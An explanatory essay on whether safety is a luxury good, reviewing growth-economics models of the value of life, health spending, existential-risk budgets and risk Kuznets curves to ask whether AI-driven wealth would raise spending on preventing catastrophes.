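# Safety as a luxury good: would wealth from AI raise spending on preventing catastrophes?

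## What it means to call safety a luxury

Economists call a good a luxury when people spend a growing share of their income on it as they get richer. Some economists who study long-run growth think safety is a luxury in this sense. In their view, richer societies value staying alive more highly relative to other things, spend more on protecting life, and may even choose to slow down growth that endangers it. The idea is relevant to artificial intelligence (AI) because advanced AI could make whole societies much richer. If it does, and people keep the preferences they have today, would they spend more to prevent catastrophes, meaning disasters such as a pandemic or a nuclear war that kill on a very large scale? Would they spend more to prevent an existential catastrophe, which would end humanity or permanently destroy its prospects?

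Holding preferences fixed helps isolate the effect of wealth, which matters because AI could also raise spending on safety in other ways. It could persuade voters that a danger is real, give officials better forecasts, or help governments check that others are keeping a treaty. If a country doubles its budget for pandemic defence after one of these changes, its higher income may have contributed nothing. AI may also keep changing what people want. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, points out that AI systems can persuade people while responding to their choices, and so become very good at satisfying wants that they helped to create. In a real society, all these causes would operate at once.

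### Necessities, luxuries and a tenfold rise in income

The income elasticity of a good is the percentage by which spending on it rises when income rises by one per cent. At an elasticity of exactly one, spending on the good stays a constant share of income. A good with an elasticity between zero and one is a necessity. Food is the textbook case, because richer households spend more on it but a smaller share of their income. A good with an elasticity above one is a luxury. A luxury in this sense need not be frivolous, and chemotherapy would count as one if richer people spent a larger share of their income on it.

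If the elasticity stays constant at η while income grows by a factor of k, spending grows by a factor of k^η and its share of income by a factor of k^(η−1). Suppose a household earns $50,000 and spends $500, or 1 per cent, on safety, and its income then rises tenfold to $500,000. With an elasticity of 0.6, its spending on safety rises about fourfold, to roughly $1,990, and the share falls to 0.4 per cent. With an elasticity of 1.3, spending rises about twentyfold, to nearly $10,000, and the share doubles to 2 per cent.

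The two elasticities are only illustrations, but they show how much faster spending grows on a luxury than on a necessity when income rises a lot. The difference is easy to miss when income only doubles, because the household then spends about 1.5 times as much on safety if it is a necessity and about 2.5 times as much if it is a luxury. The calculation also assumes that the elasticity stays the same as income rises. An estimate from people who earn between $30,000 and $100,000 may be a poor guide to a society ten times richer than any that has existed.

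### The value of a life and the value of a dollar

Economists value small reductions in danger using the value of a statistical life (VSL), the total people would pay for small cuts in risk that add up to one death avoided. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their own chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, they would pay $10 million in total to avoid one expected death, so their VSL is $10 million. Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, applies the same figure to a much larger danger in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026). He multiplies $10 million by a 1 per cent risk of death and concludes that a person would pay $100,000 to remove that risk, more than a year's gross domestic product (GDP, the value of everything an economy produces) per head. He adds that the calculation ignores how effective the protection is. It also applies a measure of tiny risks to a risk a thousand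 times greater, where what people can afford may limit how much they would pay.

The VSL should rise with income partly because of diminishing marginal utility, which means that each extra dollar of consumption brings less benefit than the one before. Jones (2025) remarks that nobody needs a fourth flat-screen television or a third iPhone, while people who already live well would like more years of living well. Economists measure how fast the benefit declines with γ, the curvature of utility. In the usual formula, the benefit of one more dollar is proportional to c^(−γ), where c is consumption. If consumption rises tenfold, an extra dollar is worth a tenth as much as before when γ is 1, a hundredth as much when γ is 2, and a thousandth as much when γ is 3. A rich person with a high γ therefore loses very little benefit by spending a dollar on safety. *Life and Growth* (Jones, 2016) uses this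 reasoning to show that the value of life may rise faster than consumption.

A high γ and a rising VSL are not enough to make safety a luxury in the sense of the tenfold example. The VSL measures the most that people would pay for a given cut in risk, while spending depends on how much protection they buy and what it costs them. If technology made vaccines very cheap, a society could value life far more than earlier generations did and have far more protection, yet spend a smaller share of its income on protection.

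Protection against catastrophes is mostly a public good. It benefits everyone whether or not they paid, so each person has a reason to let others pay. A driver can buy a safer car and keep the benefit, but nobody can buy a lower chance of nuclear war for themselves alone. How much more people pay for their own safety as they grow richer may therefore be weak evidence of what they would contribute to everyone's.

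### More money, a larger share, less danger

Someone who expects wealth to bring safety may mean that a richer society will spend more on safety, that it will spend a larger share of its income on safety, or that the danger itself will fall. The second is the strict meaning of calling safety a luxury. People debating growth and risk tend to switch between these claims without distinguishing them, and the first two are much easier to satisfy than the third.

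Spending on safety rises with income whenever its income elasticity is above zero, so an increase in spending does not show that safety is a luxury. The household with an elasticity of 0.6 quadruples its spending on safety, but safety falls from 1 per cent of its budget to 0.4 per cent. A larger share does not guarantee less danger either, since the danger may grow along with the economy. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) takes this possibility from the work of the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. In his model, larger economies face a greater chance of existential catastrophe each year, other things being equal.

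A formula makes the point exact. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), whose title borrows a slang term for the probability that AI ends humanity, sets out an equation from this literature for the hazard rate, the chance of catastrophe per year:

m = m̃ · C^ε · H^(−β)

Here C is consumption, H is safety goods, m̃ is a constant, ε sets how strongly consumption raises the hazard rate, and β sets how strongly safety goods lower it. Suppose consumption rises about tenfold, safety goods rise in proportion to the money spent on them, and ε is 1. A society with an elasticity of 1.3 then has 20 times as many safety goods. If β is also 1, its hazard rate halves. If β is only 0.5, because each further safety measure achieves less than the last, its hazard rate more than doubles, even though it spends twice as large a share of its income on protection. With an elasticity of 0.6 and both exponents at 1,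 spending on safety rises fourfold, but the hazard rate still rises to two and a half times its original level.

These exponents are invented, and real ones are hard to estimate because there is no long record of existential catastrophes. The arithmetic still illustrates that wealth makes a society safer through spending only if safety spending grows faster than the danger, after allowing for how effective the spending is, and goes to the danger in question. A society could spend its new safety budget on private clinics and sturdier houses without improving its defences against engineered viruses. The hazard rate could also fall without a rise in spending if a cheap and effective defence became available.

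### How much richer AI might make people

Interest in the question is growing because economists have begun to take the possibility of very fast growth seriously, though most still expect something milder. US income per person has grown by roughly 2 per cent a year for 150 years, and Jones thinks it distinctly possible that automating intelligence will speed this up. He also expects "weak links" to delay the gains, because when a product needs many different tasks, the slowest one limits output, however fast machines do the rest. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises an illustrative calculation from his essay: even if AI replaced all cognitive labour, half of the economy's inputs, GDP would rise by 19 per cent, probably over decades.

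*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) fits a model of automation to US data and runs it forward, showing how much growth depends on the weak links. If AI continues past patterns, annual growth reaches only 2.5 per cent by 2075. If the whole economy behaves like the computer industry, income in the model becomes infinite around 2060, but even then growth explodes only once machines have taken over the last tasks.

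The review *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek 2023; revised in the *Annual Review of Economics*, 2026) explains why automating the last tasks matters so much. Machines and workers now complement each other, so a shortage of workers limits what extra machines can add. Once machines can do all the work, including building more machines, that limit disappears, and extra output can go into machines that produce still more. Land and other natural resources would still limit growth, but they earn less than 5 per cent of income today. In the model with a fixed resource, long-run growth equals the pace of technological progress divided by the share of income that does not go to capital. If technology improves by 1 per cent a year, growth is about 1.5 per cent when capital earns a third of income and 20 per cent when it earns 95 per cent. Trammell and Korinek are less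 certain about the effects of automating research alone, and they find no sign of an acceleration in economic data so far.

Shorter-term projections vary about as widely. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the AI company Anthropic's research institute, calculate what different assumptions about AI imply for US GDP in 2030. It is 1.6 per cent higher than it would be without AI in their modest scenario, 8.3 per cent higher in the substantial one and 32 per cent higher in the extreme one, where annual growth reaches 15 per cent. They attach no probabilities to the scenarios and leave catastrophic risks out of the model. Forecasters tend to expect effects near the lower end of this range. In the 2026 survey *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median respondent in each of five groups, including academic economists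 and employees of AI companies, expected annual growth of 2.5 per cent, compared with official and private long-run forecasts of about 1.7 per cent. On average, the economists surveyed gave a 14 per cent probability to rapid progress, in which AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Even in that case, they forecast growth of only 3.3 per cent in 2030 and 3.5 per cent in 2050, according to Wladawsky-Berger's (2026) summary.

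Compounding turns these rates into very different waiting times for the tenfold rise. The figures below hold each rate constant, which no source predicts.

| Growth path | Growth per year | Years until income is ten times higher |
|---|---|---|
| US average over the past 150 years (Jones) | 2% | 116 |
| Median forecast (*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*) | 2.5% | 93 |
| Economists' forecast for 2050 under rapid progress (Wladawsky-Berger) | 3.5% | 67 |
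| Extreme scenario in 2030 (Korinek and colleagues) | 15% | 16 |

The first row is income per person and the others are total GDP, so if the population grows, individual incomes would take somewhat longer to rise than the lower rows suggest. The gains might also be shared unequally. In the extreme scenario, labour's share of national income falls from 60 to 45 per cent. Wages in cognitive jobs end up 11.5 per cent below where they would have been without AI, while other wages end up 34 per cent above. In most of Trammell and Korinek's models of full automation, labour's share falls further, towards zero. A society can become ten times richer on average while many of its members do not, and what the new money buys then depends on how much the owners of capital, and whoever taxes them, value safety.

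Even if safety is a luxury, the danger from AI could arrive decades before the income that would make people willing to pay for protection. Jones argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks. An economy needs nearly all its tasks automated before incomes soar, whereas someone who wants to do harm needs to break only one link, for instance by using an AI that excels at programming to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

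### Obedient AI and the neglect of catastrophe

Many people hope that AI systems will faithfully serve their principals, the people, firms and governments whose wishes they carry out. But if principals neglect a catastrophic risk, meaning they spend less on preventing it than an ordinary cost-benefit test would justify, an AI that does what they ask will neglect it too, however competent it is. A finance ministry that wants quick growth and gives little thought to pandemics would get quick growth, and its pandemic budget would stay as small as before.

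According to the luxury argument, spending on prevention can rise without any disobedience from the AI. If principals spend little on prevention because they are not yet rich, they will ask for more of it as AI makes them richer, though their preferences stay the same, and the AI will carry out the new requests as faithfully as the old. *The Economics of p(doom)* describes how this could fail. If developers fix an AI's values before people have noticed that rising consumption raises the risk of extinction, the risk may be underestimated and protective measures may never be taken. The paper also acknowledges that a lack of coordination could prevent a society from turning to safety as the danger grows.

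So the effect of wealth on safety spending depends largely on why principals neglect catastrophes. Low income is one possible reason, and wealth would remove it. Other reasons, such as expecting someone else to pay or fearing that a rival will pull ahead, do not obviously weaken as incomes rise. As Jones notes, AI laboratories do not take into account all the risk they impose on others. Most of that risk would still fall on others if a laboratory had ten times the revenue.

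## Models in which the value of life rises faster than income

If principals neglect catastrophes because they are not yet rich, the value they place on staying alive must rise faster than their incomes. Growth economists get this result from a standard formula for how much people benefit from consumption. Most of the disagreement is over the curvature γ, a number whose value the formula does not fix.

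### What a year of life is worth

Write u(c) for the benefit, or utility, that a person gets from living one year with consumption c. The formula is:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

The formula includes the constant ū because economists assign death a utility of zero. When γ is above 1, the other term is negative (with γ = 2 it equals −1/c), so without ū the formula would imply that everybody is better off dead. When γ is above 1, ū is also the upper limit on the utility of a year of life, because the negative term shrinks towards zero as consumption grows.

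To turn utility into money, divide u(c) by the benefit of one more dollar, which is c^(−γ). Dividing by c as well gives the value of a year of life as a multiple of a year's consumption:

v(c) = ū · c^(γ−1) − 1/(γ−1)

When γ is 1, the expression becomes ū + ln c. An extra dollar matters less to the rich, so they will pay more for a year of life. Whether the amount they will pay also grows faster than consumption depends on γ.

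*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023) values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, roughly six times the $40,000 or so that an average American consumes in a year. *Life and Growth*, also by Jones, uses a ratio of 3.5. Suppose the ratio is 5 today and consumption rises tenfold, from $40,000 to $400,000.

| γ | Value of a year of life today, in years of consumption | After consumption rises tenfold | The same in dollars | Implied income elasticity |
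|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 59 | $23.6 million | 2.1 |
| 1.5 | 5 | 20 | $8.1 million | 1.6 |
| 1 | 5 | 7.3 | $2.9 million | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 2.9 | $1.2 million | 0.8 |

For example, with γ = 2, ū has to be 6 to make the ratio 5 today, so after a tenfold rise in consumption the ratio is 6 × 10 − 1 = 59. The elasticities in the last column are averages over the whole tenfold rise, using consumption in place of income. In every row, the dollar value of a year of life rises from $200,000. Even at γ = 0.5 it rises nearly sixfold, but income rises tenfold, so the value of life falls relative to consumption.

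At a given level of income, the elasticity of the value of life is γ + 1/v. If v is 5, the value of life rises faster than income whenever γ is above 0.8. When γ is above 1, the 1/v term shrinks toward zero as people get richer, so the elasticity approaches γ.

### Where economists get γ

Economists can't observe γ directly, so they infer it from people's choices. They look at how much extra return investors demand for holding risky assets, with a higher return implying a higher γ, and at how workers' hours respond to wages. Jones reports that these two literatures point to values above 1, and that values above 1.5 are common. Economists can also infer γ from saving, because in the usual specification 1/γ measures how readily people shift spending between years when interest rates change. Robert Hall's 1988 work and several later studies of household data find that people shift it rather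 little, which suggests a γ above about 1.3. Two other studies, from 2003 and 2006, find much more willingness to shift spending, which would put γ below 1.

In all these choices, people trade dollars against dollars. Predicting the value of life from them relies on the formula's assumption that a single number determines both how people feel about financial risk and how much more they would pay to stay alive if they were richer. That assumption could be wrong.

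Measurements of the value of life test it more directly, but they conflict. Jones cites two studies that follow the same country over time, in which the value of life rises about twice as fast as income, as a γ of around 2 would imply. He also cites a survey comparing many studies, in which it rises more slowly than income. Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York leans towards the lower estimates in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* (dated 2023 on the title slide, which must be a mistake, since the paper he discusses is from 2025). He takes an elasticity of between 0.5 and 1 from the literature, subtracts the 1/v term, and gets a γ of about 0.3 to 0.8. If he is right, the value of life rises no faster than income, and safety is not a luxury in most of the models that follow.

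### Health care

*The Value of Life and the Rise in Health Spending* (Hall and Jones, 2007) used the formula to ask whether a sensible population would choose to spend a growing share of its resources on health care as it got richer. In the United States that share rose from 5.2 per cent in 1950, as Hall and Jones note in a draft, to about 15 per cent by the middle of the 2000s, and many people saw waste in the increase.

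In Hall and Jones's model, people can spend on ordinary consumption or on health, and health spending buys extra years of life. An extra year brings a full year's worth of utility however rich people are, so as income grows they shift spending from consumption to health. They do this even though health spending has sharply diminishing returns, which Hall and Jones stress in another draft. Health is therefore a luxury in the model, with an income elasticity well above one. In most of their simulations, the optimal share of income to spend on health exceeds 30 per cent by 2050, and The Incidental Economist's *Counterpoint* quotes a range of 23 to 45 per cent. If incomes kept growing for ever, the share could in principle approach 100 per cent.

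These figures describe what people ought to choose given their preferences, but actual health spending can rise for other reasons, such as insurance that hides prices from patients. Jones mentions a study by Acemoglu, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo that used oil-price swings to isolate the effect of local income in the southern United States. They found that hospital spending rose by only 0.7 per cent when income rose by 1 per cent. Jones replies that those income changes were too local to change the health insurance on offer, and that they were temporary, so households might reasonably have smoothed their spending. This is a fair reply, but it leaves the long-run effect of income unmeasured.

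### When a society stops taking risks

*Life and Growth* extends the reasoning from medicine to the growth of the whole economy. In what Jones calls a "Russian roulette" model, each generation decides whether to do research. Research usually raises consumption by a fixed percentage ḡ, but with a small probability π it causes a disaster that kills the generation. Doing research is worthwhile as long as:

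ḡ > π/(1−π) × v(c)

The left side is the gain in consumption, and the right side is the risk of death times the value of life, v. If v rises with consumption, the right side eventually exceeds the left, and a rich enough society stops doing research even though the research is no more dangerous than before.

Suppose research raises consumption by 2 per cent and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing disaster. A generation should stop the research once its life is worth about 20 times its consumption. If that ratio is 5 today, a society with γ = 2 stops when it is about three and a half times richer, and one with γ = 1.5 when it is about ten times richer. With γ = 1 it stops only after becoming a few million times richer, and with γ = 0.5 it never stops. So the claim that rich societies will give up risky growth is true but of no practical importance at γ = 1, and it becomes relevant to AI only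 when γ is well above 1.

In the model, society can only choose whether or not to do research. In an earlier draft, Jones let each generation choose how fast to grow, with faster growth killing more people. In that version, growth slows gradually as people get richer, and stops when γ is 1 or more. But if the death rate rises more than proportionally with growth, slow growth becomes so safe that consumption keeps rising forever, but more and more slowly.

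A fuller version adds research that saves lives. Scientists and workers can produce either consumption goods or life-saving goods, such as drugs and seat belts. When each person has h life-saving goods, the death rate is h^(−β), where β sets how strongly these goods reduce deaths. The value of each life saved rises with income at a pace that depends on γ − 1, while the number of deaths left to prevent falls at a pace that depends on β. Safety takes a growing share of spending only if γ − 1 is greater than β.

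This condition is stricter than the one for the value of life to rise faster than income. Suppose both kinds of goods become ten times more plentiful and β is 0.25. The death rate then falls to 56 per cent of its old level. With γ = 2, the value of life relative to consumption rises almost twelvefold, so the total value of preventing the remaining deaths rises more than sixfold, and society moves resources into safety. With γ = 1, the value of life relative to consumption rises by less than half, and the total falls by about a fifth. Society then moves resources out of safety, even though the value of life has risen relative to income.

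Jones estimates β from trends in American mortality and health spending. Between 1960 and 2007, age-adjusted death rates fell by 1.2 per cent a year while real health spending grew by 4.1 per cent a year. If spending caused the whole decline, β would be about 0.29, and more careful estimates by Hall and Jones lie between 0.10 and 0.25. Safety is therefore a luxury in the model if γ is above about 1.3. Most of the evidence from finance puts γ above that level, but the lower estimates based on the value of life do not.

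When γ is high enough, consumption grows more slowly than it could. Across the values Jones tries, it grows at between 33 and 79 per cent of its feasible rate, with an average of 56 per cent. Unlike in the Russian roulette model, consumption growth doesn't stop, and GDP growth doesn't slow in the long run, because the scientists and workers who leave the consumption sector produce life-saving goods instead. In the Russian roulette model the danger comes from discovery itself, so only ending discovery removes it, whereas in the fuller model people can protect themselves by buying life-saving goods. Jones admits that economists have little information about which assumption is better.

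He does find signs that research has moved in the direction the model predicts. Health's share of American research and development rose from about 7 per cent in 1960 to about 25 per cent in 2007, and in a group of eight rich countries it rose from 9 per cent in 1991 to 16 per cent in 2006. Medical equipment and drugs made up about 4 per cent of American patents in 1963 and more than 13 per cent in 1999. He notes that the match is loose, since health research includes cosmetic surgery and leaves out safer highways. If insurance or ageing pushed up health spending, health research would have grown too, whatever the value of γ. The figures also don't separate out research on preventing catastrophes, which could have stagnated while cancer research boomed.

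### Disasters that leave people poorer but alive

The results so far all depend on people dying. Jones refers to work by Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck on using the VSL to judge how much avoiding catastrophes is worth, and the title of one of their papers distinguishes lost consumption from lost lives. Income affects these losses very differently.

Imagine a disaster that kills nobody but has a 10 per cent chance of cutting everyone's consumption by 20 per cent. The largest share w of consumption that a person would give up to remove the risk satisfies:

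(1−w)^(1−γ) = 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8^(1−γ)

Consumption cancels out of the equation because it enters both sides as the same factor, c^(1−γ), and ū cancels because nobody dies. With γ = 2 the share is 2.4 per cent, or about $980 for someone living on $40,000 and $9,800 for someone living on $400,000. A higher γ raises the share for rich and poor alike. The elasticity stays at exactly one, so protection of this kind is never a luxury.

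With γ = 2 and a ratio of 5, a person on $40,000 would pay 0.5 per cent of a year's consumption to avoid a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a year of life, and a person on $400,000 would pay about 5.6 per cent. A severe pandemic or a nuclear war would both kill people and make survivors poorer, but the luxury argument applies only to the deaths. On this arithmetic, a government that thinks of a catastrophe mainly as lost output has no reason to spend a larger share of its budget on preventing it as the country gets richer.

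### Gambling on AI

Extinction is the extreme case, because everyone loses everything. *The A.I. Dilemma* deals with an AI that makes people much richer but might kill them all. In its simplest model, the AI raises growth to 10 per cent a year and has a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity in each year it runs. Jones chose such fast growth to be generous about AI's benefits, and he calls the risk figures "completely made up".

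Society should run the AI until v reaches 10, the growth rate divided by the annual risk. If v starts at 6, a society with γ = 1 runs the AI for 40 years, becomes 55 times richer and accepts a one in three chance of extinction. With γ = 2, it runs the AI for four and a half years, raises its consumption by 57 per cent and accepts a 4 per cent chance of extinction. With γ = 3, it stops after less than two and a half years. If the annual risk is 2 per cent, the threshold for v falls to 5, which is below the starting value, so society should never switch the AI on for any of these values of γ.

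In a second model, society accepts a one-time risk of extinction instead of an annual one. If it survives, it gets 10 per cent growth for ever instead of 2 per cent, or a "singularity" that delivers infinite consumption at once. Jones also considers the case in which AI halves the ordinary death rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent a year, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The table shows the largest extinction risk worth accepting in each case.

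| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With γ at 2 or 3, utility has a ceiling and people are already close to it, so infinite consumption is barely worth more than fast growth. With γ at 1 or below, there is no ceiling, and society should accept any risk short of certain extinction in exchange for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and sees it as a reason to prefer a higher γ. Anyone who prefers Lashkari's range of 0.3 to 0.8 has to accept that gamble or stop using the formula for very large changes in consumption. The second option seems reasonable, but it would also remove the basis for predicting what a society ten times richer would do.

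Longer lives can justify more risk than higher consumption can, because the gain and the possible loss are both in years of life, and extra years are not subject to the ceiling that limits the value of extra consumption. In the model, people discount the future at 2 per cent a year, a rate that includes ordinary mortality. Halving the death rate lowers it to 1.5 per cent and makes the rest of a life worth a third more. Even without any extra consumption, a person would accept up to a 25 per cent chance of losing everything for that gain.

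In Jones's second model, with γ = 2 and everything else unchanged, raising consumption to ten times today's level cuts the risk that society would accept for 10 per cent growth from 4.9 per cent to about 0.5 per cent, as the luxury argument predicts. If the AI also halves the death rate, the same rise in consumption cuts the acceptable risk only from 29 to 25 per cent. Rich people should turn down gambles that offer them more goods, but they have nearly as much reason as poorer people to gamble for a longer life, and the developers of a dangerous technology could well be offering cures for cancer and heart disease.

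Caring more about future generations can either lower or raise the risk worth taking. When Jones puts much more weight on them, the risk worth taking for infinite consumption falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent at γ = 2, since there is more to lose. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change in weight raises the risk worth taking from 30 to 91 per cent, because later generations would live longer too. Part of that increase comes from population growth, since Jones holds the birth rate constant while fewer people die. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births and no discounting, doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of up to 50 per cent.

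Jones notes that his model leaves out the options of making the AI safer before using it, or waiting. The model also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. Many people think extinction is worse, and they would accept less risk.

### How much to spend against extinction

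Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, takes up the first omission. AI is coming anyway, it carries a one-time risk of extinction, and society can spend money beforehand to reduce the risk. If s is the share of income that goes to reducing it, the best choice satisfies:

s/(1−s) = e × p × L

Here e is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent, p is the risk of extinction, and L is the value of a person's remaining life as a multiple of a year's consumption. He divides a VSL of $10 million by annual consumption of $56,000 to get an L of about 180. He takes p to be 1 per cent and suggests 0.01 as a plausible minimum for e. Multiplying the three gives 0.018, so it could be worth spending at least 1.8 per cent of GDP, even if people care only about themselves.

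Jones's full calculation gives a much larger budget. In the baseline, the risk is 1 per cent and arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter. The best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 per cent. Most of the gap between 1.8 and 15.8 per cent comes from e, which is about 0.275 at the baseline solution, 27 times the rough figure. The recommended budget therefore depends heavily on how well safety spending works, which Jones sets by assumption.

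Changing one assumption at a time gives budgets between 5.9 and 29.5 per cent of GDP. The lowest comes from assuming that spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, and the highest from assuming that people also care about a future generation the size of the present one. If spending is more effective than in the baseline, the best budget falls to 12.5 per cent, because society can get most of the benefit for less money. Jones then ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges, including risks between 0 and 2 per cent. The best budget averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP and was at least 1 per cent in about 65 per cent of the runs.

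The best budget was zero in 33.1 per cent of cases. Spending nothing is best when the first dollar buys safety worth less than a dollar. This happens when the product of three numbers is below 1: the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate, the number of years available, and what people would pay to remove that risk, in years of GDP. In the baseline the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If the risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the product drops to 0.3 and the best budget is zero. Someone who thinks the danger from AI is very small, or that nobody knows how to reduce it, can therefore accept all of Jones's economics and still oppose any spending.

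Jones compares the risk from AI with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent. Many experts put the danger from AI at least that high. Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP during the pandemic as they cut back on work, travel and shopping, though Jones concedes that nobody thinks this was the ideal amount. The behaviour is also poor evidence about prevention, since people who stayed at home were mostly protecting themselves from a disease that was already killing people around them. A Covid paper he wrote with Hall and Peter Klenow estimated that Americans would have been willing to pay 28 per cent of GDP to avoid the pandemic, far more than had been spent on preventing one. That estimate used an early mortality figure of 0.44 per cent.

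These calculations use today's incomes, which is a problem for the idea that greater wealth will end the neglect of safety. Jones concludes that society, with GDP of about $85,000 per person, is very likely already spending too little to reduce the risk from AI. If so, people can afford the protection now, and something other than low income is keeping them from buying it.

His equation can also show whether protection against extinction would be a luxury, although his own cases hold today's income fixed and vary the value of life after AI arrives. Suppose income is ten times higher, γ is 2, the value of life rises as in the table for a starting ratio of 5, and a given amount of protection costs the same as now. In the baseline, the best budget then becomes about five and a half times larger, but its share of income falls from 15.8 to about 8.7 per cent. Safety is a necessity in this case,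 even though the value of life has risen more than a hundredfold in dollars, because this budget already removes nearly all the risk that money can remove and further spending would achieve almost nothing.

Two changes reverse the result. If protection gets more expensive in line with income, perhaps because it consists mainly of skilled people's time, the share rises from 15.8 to about 41 per cent. If the risk is only 0.1 per cent, the share rises from zero to about 5.5 per cent, because only the richer society finds it worth spending even the first dollar on protection. Whether protection is a luxury therefore also depends on how much risk spending can remove and on whether the price of removing it rises in line with income.

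### Lashkari's doubts

Lashkari praises Jones for taking on a question that lacks data, but doubts most of the inputs. He finds the comparison with Covid shaky because people knew what the disease did and what lockdowns cost, whereas the danger from AI is more speculative and nobody is sure how much a dollar of mitigation would reduce it. Climate change may be a closer parallel, with better understood probabilities. He puts American spending on climate mitigation and prevention at 0.6 to 1.2 per cent of GDP, well below Jones's average, though this could equally mean that the country neglects climate change too.

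Lashkari is also wary of the estimates of risk. Jones's 1 per cent is lower than the median answers in a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, which put existential risk at 5 or 10 per cent depending on the question. Lashkari lists reasons why such answers might be unreliable, including that people misjudge small probabilities and that a question's wording affects the answers. He also quotes critics who think the survey adopted the outlook of people already worried about extinction. If Jones's 1 per cent were halved, the budget would still be 8.3 per cent of GDP, so an error of that size would not overturn the case for spending, though a tenfold error would.

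A deeper problem is that Jones treats the speed of AI development and spending on safety as separate choices. Lashkari notes that most concrete proposals for reducing catastrophic risk would also affect development. Licensing a large training run, for example, may take very little money but reduce growth a lot. A society might then spend a small share of GDP on safety and still give up a lot of growth, or spend heavily on safety research while the same companies use the results to build more powerful systems faster. The budget share alone would be misleading in both cases, and the risk would depend on how fast the economy grew.

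## Models in which growth first raises and then lowers the risk of extinction

Jones treats the speed of AI development and spending on safety as separate choices, and Lashkari objects to separating them. A few growth models combine the two. In these models, technology makes people richer and the world more dangerous, while rising wealth makes people willing to give up more consumption for safety. If the danger grows faster at first and the willingness to give up consumption catches up later, the hazard rate rises and then falls as society grows richer. This pattern is called an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the economist Simon Kuznets, who suggested in 1955 that income inequality follows the same path.

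### Pollution as the template

The other models are based on one that the economist Nancy Stokey published in 1998 to explain pollution. In her model, an economy could produce A with its dirtiest and most productive methods. It chooses how dirty its methods are, a number x between 0 and 1, then consumes C = A·x and emits pollution of A·x^β. With β = 2, giving up the first tenth of consumption removes about a fifth of the pollution, and each further tenth removes less.

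Poor people value extra consumption so much that they set x at 1 and accept the pollution, which grows in step with output. Past a certain income they start to clean up, and how pollution changes after that depends on γ. In a simplified version, suppose that the harm is proportional to pollution, β is 2, and potential output A rises eightfold after the turning point.

| γ | Share of potential output consumed | Consumption | Pollution |
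|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | doubles | halves |
| 1 | 35% | 2.8 times higher | unchanged |
| 0.5 | 50% | 4 times higher | doubles |

In every row, richer people give up a larger share of what they could consume, but pollution falls only if γ is above 1. Whether real pollution follows this curve is an empirical question.

### From pollution to extinction

In Stokey's model, pollution makes each year of life a little worse. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner 2019), a draft of a paper issued in 2020, adapts the idea to catastrophes that end all future years. People in its model work as producers or scientists, and either group can work on consumption or safety. The hazard rate follows the equation in the first section, with the exponents ε for consumption and β for safety goods. The model uses total consumption and total safety goods, not amounts per head, because climate change depends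 on total emissions and the risk of a laboratory escape depends on the total amount of hazardous research. The size of the economy therefore affects the hazard rate. If both totals grow tenfold and β is 1, the hazard rate falls to about a third of its old level when ε is 0.5 and more than triples when ε is 1.5.

If ε is larger than β and society always devotes the same fraction of its people to safety, the hazard rate grows without limit. Aschenbrenner then lets people choose the fraction. As they get richer, they value life more relative to consumption and move workers and scientists into safety, even without any special concern for distant generations. When ε exceeds β by a lot and the returns to research diminish quickly, no allocation can prevent an eventual catastrophe. When ε exceeds β by a moderate amount, the hazard rate rises and later falls, and faster growth raises the danger at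 first but improves the odds of long-run survival. *The Risks of Stagnation (Article for Works in Progress)* concludes more bluntly that stagnation is the risky option and growth leads to safety.

### The planner's choice

Philip Trammell, an economist then at Oxford, and Aschenbrenner rebuilt the model in a simpler form in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). They begin without any safety policy. Each level of technology has its own hazard rate, and humanity must pass through every level as it advances. Its chance of surviving is e^(−X), where X, the cumulative risk, is the sum of the hazard rates over all years. Fifty years at a hazard rate of 0.2 per cent a year add 0.1 to X. If growth is twice as fast, humanity passes through the same levels of technology in 25 years and adds only 0.05.

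This argument concerns state risk, the risk from living with a technology. Speeding up all technology together can't increase it, because people spend less time at every dangerous level of technology. Conversely, if a shock returned the world to the technology of 1924, the hazard rate might well be lower than today's, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again. If such setbacks happened enough times, one of the standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

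None of this gives a reason to think that later technologies will be safer. For that, Trammell and Aschenbrenner add a planner, an imaginary decision-maker who chooses for everybody and discounts the future. As in Stokey's model, the planner picks x and people consume C = A·x. The hazard rate is:

δ = δ̄ · A^α · x^β

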